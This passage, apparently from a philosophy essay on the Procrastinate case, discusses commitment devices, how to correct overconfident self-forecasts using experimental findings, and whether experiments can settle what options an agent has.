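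A weak device can leave a partly naive person worse off than no device. In Dean's example, a dieter signs a contract to pay $2 if she eats a burger, thinking the fine will stop her. She has underestimated the temptation, so she eats the burger and pays the fine. Procrastinate could make the same mistake after agreeing. Suppose she accepts a penalty worth 3 for failing, believing it will raise q from 0.2 to 0.6. She expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3, or 4.8, instead of the 2 she would expect without the penalty. If the penalty raises q only to 0.3, she gets 3 − 2.1, or 0.9. Her prediction of how she will respond to the penalty may be as optimistic as the one that made her agree.

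### Correcting a stated q

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann measured a gap of about 18 percentage points between the average forecast and the average result. How Procrastinate should use this finding has to be inferred. If she put her own q at 0.614, she would value agreeing at 6.14 and agree. But if people who say 0.614 succeed 43.6 per cent of the time, agreeing is worth 4.36 and she should decline. Under Roush's rule for correcting confidence, she should lower her figure before using it, unless she has better evidence about her own accuracy.

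She probably does have better evidence, and it makes a large difference. Of the participants who reached 20 screens on the first date, 73.3 per cent did so again on the second, compared with only 9 per cent of those who had fallen short. Lowering everyone's forecast by 18 points would make it too low for many in the first group and leave it too high for many in the second. Chen and colleagues found something similar in their markets, where a correction learned from earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5 per cent. The main problem was that the prices did not distinguish the people who would succeed from those who would fail.

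A fixed rule of dropping the option has the same defect. Suppose all the participants in Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's experiment faced Procrastinate's payoffs on the second date. They would average 4.36 if they all agreed, 6 if they all declined, and about 6.7 if only those who had succeeded on the first date agreed. Agreeing is worth an average of 7.33 to the people in that last group, so always declining would leave them 1.33 worse off on average. These figures come from counting zeroes and moving sliders, so they illustrate the loss from a blanket rule but don't estimate it for academic reviews.

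No such experiment can settle whether "agree and review" is one of Procrastinate's options on Monday. A securitist could use an experiment to learn whether a firmer resolution would have changed what someone did, and so which courses of action that person could secure. But whether the person's options are limited to those courses is a question about what she ought to choose.
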